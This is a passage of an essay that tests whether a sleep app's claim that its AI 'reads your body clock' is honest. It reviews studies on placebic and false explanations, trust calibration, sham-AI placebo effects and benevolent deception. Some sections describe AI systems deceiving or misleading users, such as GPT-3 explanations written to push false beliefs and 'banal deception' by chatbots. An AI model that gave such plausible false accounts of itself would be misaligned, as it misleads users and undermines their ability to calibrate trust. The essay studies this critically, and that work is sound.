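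A description can pass the test and still be false. If most users get tired at about the time their body clocks would suggest, a network that detects tiredness will behave much like one that reads body clocks, and users who believe the wrong story will usually predict the network's behavior correctly. The two networks would behave differently only for people such as night-shift workers. The company therefore has to check cases where the two explanations predict different behavior before it defends the body-clock line as a simplification. A standard explanation tool wouldn't settle the matter either. Sullivan finds that leading methods for scoring each input's importance, and explanations of what would have changed the output, currently fail as idealizations, and suggests ways to repair them.

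### An average called an algorithm

Some descriptions are literally true but still hard to judge. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound off the true weight. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment. Others read that an algorithm had run calculations based on past participants' estimates. In a second experiment, about the chart positions of songs, the wording was less detailed. The researchers told participants either that the advice came from 275 other participants or that "an algorithm estimated" it.

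The researchers chose averaging because it let them truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm. They had good grounds for calling it an algorithm, because averaging is both a mathematical calculation and a step-by-step procedure. They define an algorithm as a series of mathematical calculations, and when they asked 226 people what the word meant, 42% described mathematics or a calculation and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure.

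The word "algorithm" still affected what people did. With the photograph, they moved 45% of the way from their first guess towards the advice when it was attributed to "an algorithm" and 30% when it was attributed to people. For the songs, the figures were 37% and 21%. But this doesn't show that they had a false belief, since they may have thought more highly of an average when it sounded like a calculation. The gap was also about the same for the photograph, where the wording mentioned the earlier participants, as for the songs, where it didn't. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that people were responding to the missing information.

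The photograph wording seems acceptable because it gave readers the source of the number. The song wording is more doubtful. Someone who reads that an algorithm estimated a song's position might imagine a program working from sales figures, and so wrongly expect the estimate to be free of the enthusiasms that skew ordinary people's guesses. Logg and colleagues asked people to define "algorithm" but not how they imagined this particular one worked, so nobody knows how many made that mistake. A company in the same position could avoid the problem by writing "the average of 275 people's guesses".

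### Deception without a deceiver

Earlier work on deceptive explanations usually assumed that somebody was trying to deceive. In *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020), a deceiver starts with a reference explanation and alters it so that people will believe a false one. The sleep company could not do this because it has no correct explanation to alter.

Several newer accounts drop the requirement of intent. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to the limits of explanation methods, people's biases and organisations' priorities, as well as to malice. The first three are present at the sleep company, where the engineers can't fully explain the network, users like a tidy story and the marketing team needs a sentence. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the media scholar Simone Natale's term *banal deception* for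 false beliefs that arise from the ordinary use of a technology, without any motive on the AI's part. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users, and 54% reported over-simplified answers, the most common kind of deceptive information in the survey. But the researchers had themselves classed over-simplification as deceptive, so the figure measures how often people notice it, not whether it deceives them.

Masters and colleagues tested how far truthful text can mislead. Fifty people chose routes on a map that showed how long each one would take, then chose again after a software assistant recommended a route, typically a longer one. One assistant produced long passages about topics such as topography and traffic signals. The researchers describe it as entirely truthful, yet it changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. Another assistant also made a self-serving recommendation, but it gave no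 explanation and listed the routes in a plain table ranked by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. The result shows that checking each sentence for truth is not enough. It doesn't show how often well-meaning writers mislead by accident, because the researchers designed the first assistant to mislead.

If deception doesn't require intent, almost anything can count as deception, because readers misunderstand even good sentences. Many philosophers prefer to call causing a false belief by accident "misleading" and reserve "deceiving" for intentional acts. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that users help to deceive themselves by filling gaps with their own expectations. They ask when ordinary assistance becomes deception, but don't give a dividing line.

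For product text, a sensible test is whether the company could foresee the misunderstanding. If one reader in a hundred imagines that the app contains a medical sensor, the company has done nothing wrong. If 30 of the 50 users in its survey think that scientists have confirmed the body-clock line, the company knows that the wording misleads users, and keeping it is a deliberate choice.

### Six wordings for the sleep app

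The verdicts below assume that the company has the trial and the typing swaps but no further evidence.

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Laboratory tests show that our AI reads your body clock from the way you type." | A lie | No such tests exist, and the company knows it. |
| "Our AI reads your body clock from the way you type." | Deceptive, though perhaps not a lie | Readers will assume that the company has established this. |
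| "Your body clock helps set when you feel sleepy. Our AI looks at the way you type." | Deceptive | Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the AI reads body clocks. |
| "Our AI suggests a bedtime based on your movement, phone use and typing." | An acceptable simplification, once the engineers have swapped the other two inputs | Readers will expect all three to matter. So far the company has evidence only for typing, on some evenings. |
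| "We think our AI may be picking up your body clock from the way you type, but we have not tested this." | Not deceptive, if the company does think so | It presents a guess as a guess. |
| "We do not know why it works." | Honest, if "it" means the app | The trial tested the whole app and not the AI. |

The pair of true sentences is the wording most likely to pass review, because a reviewer who checks each sentence separately will find nothing wrong. The admitted guess carries a smaller risk, which is that some users will remember the body clock and forget that nobody tested it. The company should therefore ask a few users, a day or two later, how they think the app works.

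## Predicting what an explanation does to trust

The colleague who wrote the body-clock line expects it to make people trust the app. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested similar predictions, often with *placebic explanations*, which are phrased as reasons but convey no information, such as "because the algorithm needs it". The body-clock line does convey something, though it may be false. But if an empty reason can raise trust, a rise in trust wouldn't show the company that users have learned anything.

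### The copier study

The term "placebic" comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. They ran an experiment at a copying machine in a university library in New York. Just before someone paid for their copies, an experimenter walked up with 5 or 20 pages and asked to go first. Some of the 120 people heard only the request, and others heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who wants to use a copier. The researchers counted the request as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the person at the machine, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

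| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues think people follow a script of agreeing to a favour when given a reason, and examine the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. When the request was large, the empty reason worked no better than no reason.

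The groups were small, and the famous jump from 60% to 93% means that 14 people agreed instead of 9. In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for small and large requests. The empty reason then raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%. The standard error of that 12.5-point difference is about 11 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference for small requests alone is statistically significant, but Gelman warns that a small study offers many possible comparisons and that some will be significant by luck. He also complains that journalists and business writers cite the study as proof that any reason will do, although the empty reason failed for large requests.

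Later experiments at copying machines did not support the original result. Folkes (1985) ran three of them, with partly different wordings, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*. People were less willing to help someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening. Two of the experiments also repeated requests from the original study, and neither reproduced its result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is reasonable, but it makes the finding much less useful to a company that wants to predict what its users will do.

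### A nutrition app and an unwanted salad

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copier study to software. Its 30 participants used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kilograms in three months. She liked salad least and preferred to avoid it if this didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

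Ten people used the app without explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw what the researchers call real explanations, which described how the algorithm used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and how certain it was about each meal. Out of ten people in each group:

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
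|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All ten people who received no explanation said they avoided the salad because the mother disliked it. The four who chose it after receiving a placebic explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

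This is very little data. Everyone in the study was German and had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without statistical tests because the groups were too small for them. If the placebic explanations had no effect and four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have picked the salad anyway, all four would land in the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

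The placebic text also promised people the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the mother was willing to give up her preference if the result depended on it, so the people who chose the salad may have been responding to the promise. If so, the study is evidence about unsupported claims of effectiveness at least as much as about empty reasons.

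The app was a mock-up. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and no algorithm calculated anyone's nutritional needs, so even the "real" explanation described something that never happened. Because it was a plausible false story about a mechanism, it resembles the body-clock line more closely than the placebic explanation does. People who read it reported high trust, but they were no more likely to choose the salad than people who had read the placebic text. Participants also didn't have to eat the salad if they chose it. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk task to match the small request at the copier, and they suggest repeating the study where mistakes matter more, such as in medicine.

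### Explanations that lower trust

A bad explanation can also make people think less of a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 students 40 photographs that a computer had supposedly labelled "cat" or "dog". Some students also saw red boxes around the parts of each photograph supposedly behind the label. In one version the boxes marked features such as eyes, ears and snouts, and in the other they marked background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers made either 95% or 70% of the labels correct. Afterwards the students predicted whether the computer would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, and estimated its overall accuracy.

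Students who had seen boxes on the background underestimated the computer's accuracy compared with students who had seen no boxes. Boxes on the animals' faces did not raise the estimates.

This seems to contradict Eiband and colleagues, but "Because the algorithm needs it" gives the reader nothing to object to, whereas a box around some grass gives a poor reason for the program's answer. A student could sensibly conclude that a program that recognises dogs by the grass around them will soon make mistakes. A false explanation probably has to be plausible, as the body-clock line is, to avoid reducing users' trust in the company.

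The same result means that a company can lose trust by telling the truth. Nourani and colleagues point out that a classifier may in fact rely on the grass, in which case the boxes that put people off are accurate. If the sleep app turned out to rely mainly on how often people pick up their phones, some users would probably think less of it after the company admitted this.

The sensible boxes may have made no difference because the students could tell a cat from a dog, so they could see every mistake and didn't need an explanation to judge the computer. The results in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) fit this. Adding explanations to a classifier never raised the trust people reported, and people distrusted a version that was right only 3% of the time, whatever explanation came with it. But after a bad night, the sleep app's users can't tell whether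 a different bedtime would have been better, so they have more reason to judge the app by its story.

### What people report and what they do

Trust measured by questionnaire and trust shown in practice don't always change together. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning* (Ooge, Kato and Verbert) reports a trial with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a working mathematics website that recommended exercises. One group read that an exercise was recommended "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Compared with a bare recommendation, this sentence didn't significantly change any of the trust scores, and most of the pupils noticed that it was meaningless. But one wrote that they trusted the algorithm because Wiski said it had recommended the exercise, and the group as a whole accepted more recommendations than pupils who got no explanation.

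With only 12 or 13 pupils in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on the trust scores. Ooge and colleagues nevertheless advise against Eiband and colleagues' suggestion to show placebic explanations until a system has enough data for real ones. Pupils in the placebic group gave the website the lowest median scores for competence and integrity. Their competence ratings were significantly lower than those of pupils who got real explanations, but not significantly lower than those of pupils who got none.

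A larger study found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants after reading their CVs and seeing an algorithm's score for how well each suited the job. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts of what had raised or lowered each score.

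When a score was wrong, its chart was wrong too. In one chart, an applicant's English counted against them, although their CV described them as fluent. The researchers expected the charts to help people catch such errors, but the charts increased *over-reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who didn't. When the scores were accurate, the charts had little effect. People who saw the charts did not report more trust in the algorithm, but they felt they understood it better, with an average of 3.04 on a five-point scale compared with 2.58 for people who didn't see them.

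The effect on wrong scores comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, though Hunsicker and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which explanations also made people accept bad advice. The charts made people correct the wrong scores less, but people still noticed that something was off. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points out of 100 on average, and from the accurate ones by 15.

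Explanations may be less likely to sway professionals doing familiar work. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants, reviewed an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. Each person saw six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. On average, they accepted 4.50 of the six with explanations and 4.44 of the six without, and their confidence in their decisions barely changed.

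Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, participants spent more of their viewing time on the suggestions (24%, up from 19%) and less on the shift plan (65%, down from 73%). Some of this must be because there was more text to read. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan, but people may also have checked less than they should have. The study can't show which is right because it didn't compare good suggestions with bad ones. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect on acceptance.

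Companies often ask users whether they are satisfied with an explanation, but the answers don't show whether the explanation is empty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. People who got placebic (empty) feedback were as satisfied as people who got useful explanations, though they learned less. The paper also describes an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. Users of the sleep app will probably assume that somebody at the company wrote the body-clock line.

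The sleep company should therefore log how often people follow the suggested bedtime, with and without the line, as well as asking how they feel about the app. It should look separately at evenings when the advice is likely to be bad, such as when a user has left the phone in another room and the movement data are useless. If people who have read the line are more likely to follow the advice on those evenings too, the line is increasing over-reliance.

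### False explanations of news headlines

The largest of these experiments tested explanations that were false rather than empty. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied 589 people in the United States. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong. Some participants got only a verdict, while others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "This is false because…" or "This is true because…".

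The main analysis covered 11,780 ratings of news headlines. In points on the five-point scale, the estimated effects on belief were:

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong verdict caused most of the harm, and the explanation increased it by a little under half. Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's starting points, since someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move towards it.

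People also believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a false explanation did not logically support the verdict than when it did. This suggests that people don't respond only to the word "because". It isn't very reassuring, though, because a competent writer can easily make a false explanation logical. People who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation.

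These explanations all concern whether a claim about the world is true, not how GPT-3 works. A false reason for believing a headline is offered as direct evidence for that headline, whereas the body-clock line gives users a reason to think well of the app in general but no reason to think that 10:40 is the right bedtime tonight. The company therefore can't use these effect sizes to predict how users will respond to its line. The experiment does show that a fluent false reason can add to the effect of a bare assertion, even when people see it only once.

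### More trust and calibrated trust

An empty or false explanation seems most likely to raise trust when users give up little by following the advice, when they can't check the results, and when nothing in the explanation strikes them as odd. All three conditions apply to the body-clock line, at least for someone deciding whether to go to bed 20 minutes early. Someone with severe insomnia who is deciding whether to use the app instead of seeing a doctor has more at stake and may read the line more critically. The evidence for this comes mostly from the copier study and is weak, so the company shouldn't count on worried users to protect themselves.

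Even if the line raises trust, this may not be good for users. They need *calibrated trust*, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. A person with calibrated trust follows good advice and rejects bad advice, so an explanation improves calibration only if it widens the gap between how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

An experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, shows the difference. They gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for judging them correctly. The following percentages, worked out from the paper's accuracy figures, cover three of the groups:

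| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| An explanation of why the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The one-sided explanation made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative, which seems slightly harsh, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. On their own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, the group that saw only the answer had the highest score, 47%. But only showing people arguments both for and against the answer reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted while still helping them recognise right ones. The groups were small, and differences of five or six points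 could be due to chance.

The body-clock line is one-sided and, unlike those explanations, the same every evening. Suppose the app suggests a good bedtime on 80 evenings out of 100 and a bad one on the other 20, and a user follows 60% of its suggestions without being able to tell which are good. The user takes good advice on 48 evenings and bad advice on 12. If the line persuades the user to follow 75% of suggestions, the user takes good advice on 60 evenings and bad advice on 15. The company will see trust rise, and the user may well be better off overall, but the user is no better at spotting a bad suggestion. If the app's advice were good on only 20 evenings out of 100, the line could raise trust just as much.

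A fixed sentence can improve calibration if it tells people when the system is likely to fail. "The app may not work well if you work nights" would do this, if the engineers had found it to be true. The body-clock line could have the opposite effect. A night-shift worker who reads that the app can detect their body clock has good reason to expect it to handle an unusual schedule, and will probably trust it more than other users do. But night-shift workers are the people the line is most likely to mislead, and the company has not tested the app on them.

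## Checking whether a false belief about the system helps the user

The colleague could also argue that even if the body-clock line is false, believing it may help people sleep better, much as some patients feel better after taking a sugar pill. This is at least a prediction that an experiment could refute.

Researchers have tested similar predictions with *sham AI*, in which they tell people that an AI function is running when none is. Any improvement therefore can't come from the AI. But the colleague needs evidence that people perform better, and most of the evidence is about what people expect beforehand or say afterwards.

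### Word puzzles and a webcam

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each word. Some participants read that an AI would watch them through their webcam, estimate their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions, and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. Like the body-clock line, this story drew on real science, since heart rate does change with mental effort. The webcam came on, but the software did nothing with the video, and the puzzles never adapted.

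The results of the first experiment cover 255 of the 369 people recruited. Most of the others were excluded because they had misunderstood the descriptions. One group read the webcam story, another read that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and the rest read that nothing would adapt. The story about mistakes raised people's expectations and their later ratings of their own performance, while the webcam story had no significant effect on either. People solved 71% of the puzzles with the story about mistakes, 68% with the webcam story and 71% when told that nothing would adapt. These differences were not significant.

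In the second experiment each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed 75:

| | With the supposed AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |

This time the webcam story did raise expectations. After finishing, participants also rated their performance higher with the AI than without it, although both ratings had dropped by more than a point out of seven. But the story didn't help them solve puzzles. Kosch and colleagues calculated that the results favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by 7.7 to 1.

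People predicted fairly accurately how well they would do with the AI, but underestimated how well they would do alone. A product that leaves users underestimating themselves in this way may not harm their performance, but it could lead them to believe they need the product.

The paper's abstract reports that expectations were positively correlated with performance. In the first experiment, people who expected to do well solved more puzzles (a correlation of 0.25), but this could reflect skill rather than an effect of belief, since people who are good at word puzzles probably know it. The second experiment compared each person's performance with and without the AI, so differences in skill can't explain its result. The more someone expected the AI to help, the better they did with it than without it (a correlation of 0.28).

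The average gain was still almost zero. If belief helped the people who expected most from the AI, the others must have done worse with it by about as much. Practice could also explain the correlation, because half the participants used the AI in the second round, after 40 puzzles without it, which could have raised both their expectations and their scores. A company can decide whether users read a story, but not how much each user expects from the AI, and here reading the story made no difference to the average score.

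People also perceived adaptation that wasn't there. In the first experiment, those who had read the webcam story agreed more than the no-AI group that the puzzles had matched their stress. So if users write to the sleep company that the app "just knows" when they are tired, the company learns very little about the network from their letters.

### Seven milliseconds

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that sham AI can change what people do. Participants saw a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They wore electrodes and read that an AI would adjust the task to their stress and performance. The screen labelled the AI "active" for half of the trials and "inactive" for the other half.

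The researchers told some participants that the AI had improved performance in the past. They told the others that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable. Both groups still expected to do better with it, and on average they did slightly better. They responded in 604 milliseconds when the AI was "active" and 611 when it was "inactive", and got 90.1% of the letters right compared with 89.4%.

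Over the 200 letters in each condition, seven milliseconds add up to 1.4 seconds. People got 23 milliseconds faster from the first half of the experiment to the second, which is about three times the seven milliseconds.

It is also doubtful that belief in the AI caused the improvement. Of the 64 participants, only 27 said afterwards that they had fully believed in it, and the effect did not depend on whether they had. Perhaps the word "active" made people try a little harder. Kloft and colleagues think that people have such high hopes of AI that a discouraging description can't overcome them. But both groups read the same account of how the AI worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether that account had any effect. If the hopes come from the word "AI", the sleep company's users will have them even if it doesn't mention body clocks.

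Expecting help from an AI can also have drawbacks. Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Villa and others in which people who expected a sham AI to support them took greater risks.

### An ordinary mouse with a scientific story

The closest match to the body-clock line is a story about a computer mouse. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with the same office mouse under three conditions. In one condition, they described it as an ordinary mouse. In another, they told them that "predictive AI" would smooth out jerky movements and speed up long ones by analysing the last quarter of a second of movement with TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, and choosing the best speed for the next tenth of a second.

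The remaining condition added a biosensor. The researchers told the students that a model called PhysioBERT would help control the cursor using their heart rate, blood oxygen and sweat, and asked them to rest their left hand on a sensor that measured nothing.

To make all this convincing, they staged a connection error, asked students to take off their watches to avoid "measurement errors", and had them confirm they had no heart conditions. Almost all the students studied technical or related subjects, yet none suspected anything, even when an interviewer asked about deception at the end.

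Clicking on targets is a good test because researchers know how to measure it precisely. Under Fitts' law, a formula from 1954, the time needed to hit a target rises with its difficulty, log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. The unit is the bit, and doubling the distance adds one bit. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives *throughput*, which in the version used here takes account of both speed and accuracy. Each student made 675 clicks, with these average results:

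| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100, lower is better) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability (0 to 100, higher is better) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Both stories raised expectations by about two points out of seven. They made no significant difference to throughput, errors, workload or usability. The ten-point drop in usability with the biosensor was significant on one statistical test, but the data did not meet that test's assumptions, and the drop was not significant on a more suitable test. If the drop is real, the sensor itself may have caused it, since one student complained of having to concentrate on the hand resting on the sensor.

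In interviews, however, students described the mouse with predictive AI as "smoother" and "faster", and one liked being able to make smaller hand movements. A company that relied on such interviews would conclude that its AI worked.

The study was big enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but not a very small one. Throughput was about 1% higher with the biosensor story than with the ordinary mouse, and Kloft and colleagues' participants were about 1% faster with a sham AI, so the two results may be consistent. The mouse study also had no condition in which the researchers called the mouse "AI-assisted" without explaining the science, so it can't show whether the technical detail raised expectations. The biosensor story raised them no further than the predictive one.

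One objection is that a user's beliefs about a mouse can have little effect, because people have used mice for years and can see at once whether they hit the target. The sleep app's users can't check a bedtime that way.

### A slider that did nothing

Users also can't easily tell whether a social media feed is as good as it could be, and their beliefs about the feed once seemed to matter a great deal. In a 2018 experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a "popularity" slider for their Twitter feed. The slider raised their satisfaction by about one point out of seven, even when it only shuffled the posts.

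Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated the test with 762 Americans, who each browsed a feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a sham slider or no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points out of seven, and the group with the working slider was the more satisfied of the two. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users also found only small effects.

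Hsu and colleagues suggest that the original sham slider may have been useful. Vaccaro and colleagues showed ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, whereas people in the later study could keep scrolling. If Hsu and colleagues are right, much of the earlier "placebo effect" was an ordinary benefit that didn't depend on a false belief. The sleep company could similarly credit the body-clock line with the benefits of a better-designed screen if it introduced both together.

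Only 64 of the 226 people given the sham slider used it, but those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to users expecting a better feed. However, people chose whether to use the slider, so the 64 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### A slow heartbeat on the wrist

The strongest case for a helpful false belief comes from a wristband that misinformed people about their own heart rate. In *EmotionCheck*, Costa and colleagues (2016) had people wear the wristband, which pulsed 60 times a minute, while they prepared and gave a speech. *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* (2024) reports that the researchers told them the pulses were their real heart rate. People who felt the slow pulses reported less anxiety than people who received no such feedback. Feeling less anxious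 before a speech is a benefit even if nothing else changes.

But the lie may not have been necessary. In a later experiment in the same line of research, participants were told that the feedback might or might not be their real heart rate, and slow pulses still lowered anxiety. Some of them may have believed it was real anyway, so belief could still explain the effect.

A study of a different wristband provides better evidence. Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, told 52 people that the wristband measured blood pressure and might vibrate. While they prepared a speech, it vibrated with a slow, heartbeat-like rhythm for 25 of them and stayed off for the rest. On a scale from 20 to 80, average anxiety rose from 30 to 38 in the vibration group and from 33 to 47 in the other group. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, also rose less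 in the vibration group, but heart rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

These people had a false belief about the device, but nobody told them that they were feeling their own heartbeat. The slow rhythm may have been enough to calm them, as slow music can. The wristband's maker took part in the study, and the difference in anxiety was only just statistically significant, so the result needs independent confirmation.

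Other studies have had less success. Wang (2023) mentions one in which a slow heartbeat vibration did not change people's anxiety ratings, and another in which it was less calming than other natural vibrations. A slow heartbeat may sometimes be unpleasant. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (2023), a review, describes people listening to a heartbeat as they walked towards the edge of a roof 20 metres up. They were more anxious when a slow heartbeat was loud than when it was soft.

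Researchers at Keio University (2021) suggest that the results may conflict because people differ in how well they sense their own heartbeat and sweating. If so, a false heart rate might calm some users and do nothing for others, and averaging the results would hide the difference.

Even if the false belief did calm Costa and colleagues' participants, the result doesn't transfer easily to the body-clock line. The whole treatment in their study was a wristband reading that reassured people about their own bodies while they were nervous. The body-clock line is a claim about software, and the app would still suggest bedtimes without it.

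### Testing the line separately from the app

The line might help most plausibly by persuading people to follow good advice. A sham AI can't test this because it has no good advice to give, whereas the sleep app does help people. Some evidence suggests that a false belief can help people persist. Hsu and colleagues describe how the dating site OkCupid, around 2014, showed users high compatibility scores regardless of the true ones. Users who saw high scores were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation as users who saw low ones. But OkCupid gave users a false prediction about each match, not a false account of how its matching worked.

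To find out whether the line helps, the company needs to give everyone the same working app and randomly vary only the text. Comparing the line with no text at all isn't enough, because an honest sentence might work just as well. The trial could include these alternatives:

| Text shown instead of the body-clock line | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Whether the line helps at all |
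| "Our AI suggests a bedtime based on your movement, phone use and typing." | Whether mentioning the body clock adds anything to a plain description |
| "In our trial, people who used the app slept 22 minutes longer on average." | Whether honest evidence encourages people as much as the line does |
| "We think our AI may be picking up your body clock from the way you type, but we have not tested this." | Whether the line still helps when the company admits that it is a guess |

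Only an advantage over all the honest texts would support the colleague's argument, and the trial would have to be large to detect one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts at the usual level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16*σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of people's sleep and *δ* is the difference that the company wants to detect. If *σ* is 45 minutes, finding the app's original 22-minute benefit takes about 67 people in each group. A sentence will probably do much less than a whole app. Finding a five-minute benefit takes about 1,300 people in each group, or 6,500 for all five texts. The company's original trial, with about 200 people in each group, could reliably have found a difference of 13 minutes or more.

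The company should measure sleep with a sensor and also ask people how they slept. In the puzzle and mouse experiments, people's impressions of the AI were better than their results. Kosch and colleagues also cite an analysis of 130 medical studies in which placebos changed what patients reported but not what doctors could measure. If readers of the line feel more rested without sleeping longer, they have gained something, but the company can't claim that the line lengthens sleep. It should ask only some participants what they expect from the app, because Hsu and colleagues warn that the question itself can strengthen expectations.

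The trial should also last for months. The sham-AI experiments each took a single session (about 70 minutes for Kloft and colleagues' laboratory study), and none checked whether people still believed in the AI a week later. Kosch and colleagues found that expectations had already dropped by the end of the session, and could not say whether they would disappear or turn negative with longer use. A user who goes to bed early because of the body-clock line and then sleeps badly for a week may stop believing it, and perhaps stop using an app that would have helped.

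Finally, the company should recruit people like its customers. Students and online volunteers without sleep problems could show a small benefit while people with insomnia showed none, and an average over all users could hide harm to night-shift workers. The company should decide before the trial to report results for people with insomnia and night-shift workers separately, and should recruit enough of each to detect a benefit or harm.

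## Weighing a benefit against the deception

Suppose the company runs its trial and finds that people who read the body-clock line follow the app's advice more often than people who see no explanation. Sham-AI experiments by Kosch et al. and other researchers give little reason to expect this, but it could happen. The colleague could then argue, as some software designers do, that deceiving people is sometimes good for them.

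Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013), in *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, define *benevolent deception* as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. They were responding to industrial designer Dieter Rams's maxim that "good design is honest". In their view, the stigma around deception had led researchers to focus on eliminating malicious deception and to ignore cases where deception helps.

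### Wrong numbers and dummy buttons

Adar became interested in the subject as a student, after learning how telephone engineers had handled a fault in the 1960s. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes how the first electronic exchanges occasionally misrouted a call. The engineers could have cut the caller off or played an error message, but they let the call go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed that they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. They were spared an error message, and the telephone company kept its reputation for equipment that never failed.

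Adar and colleagues analyse such cases with a model borrowed from criminology, which looks at motive, means and opportunity. Applied to three of Adar's examples and to the body-clock line, it gives:

| | Motive | Means | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone exchange | Hiding the equipment's errors | Connecting the caller to a wrong number | People do misdial, and callers can't see the exchange |
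| Lift button that does nothing | Giving impatient passengers a sense of control | A button that looks like the working ones | The doors soon close anyway |
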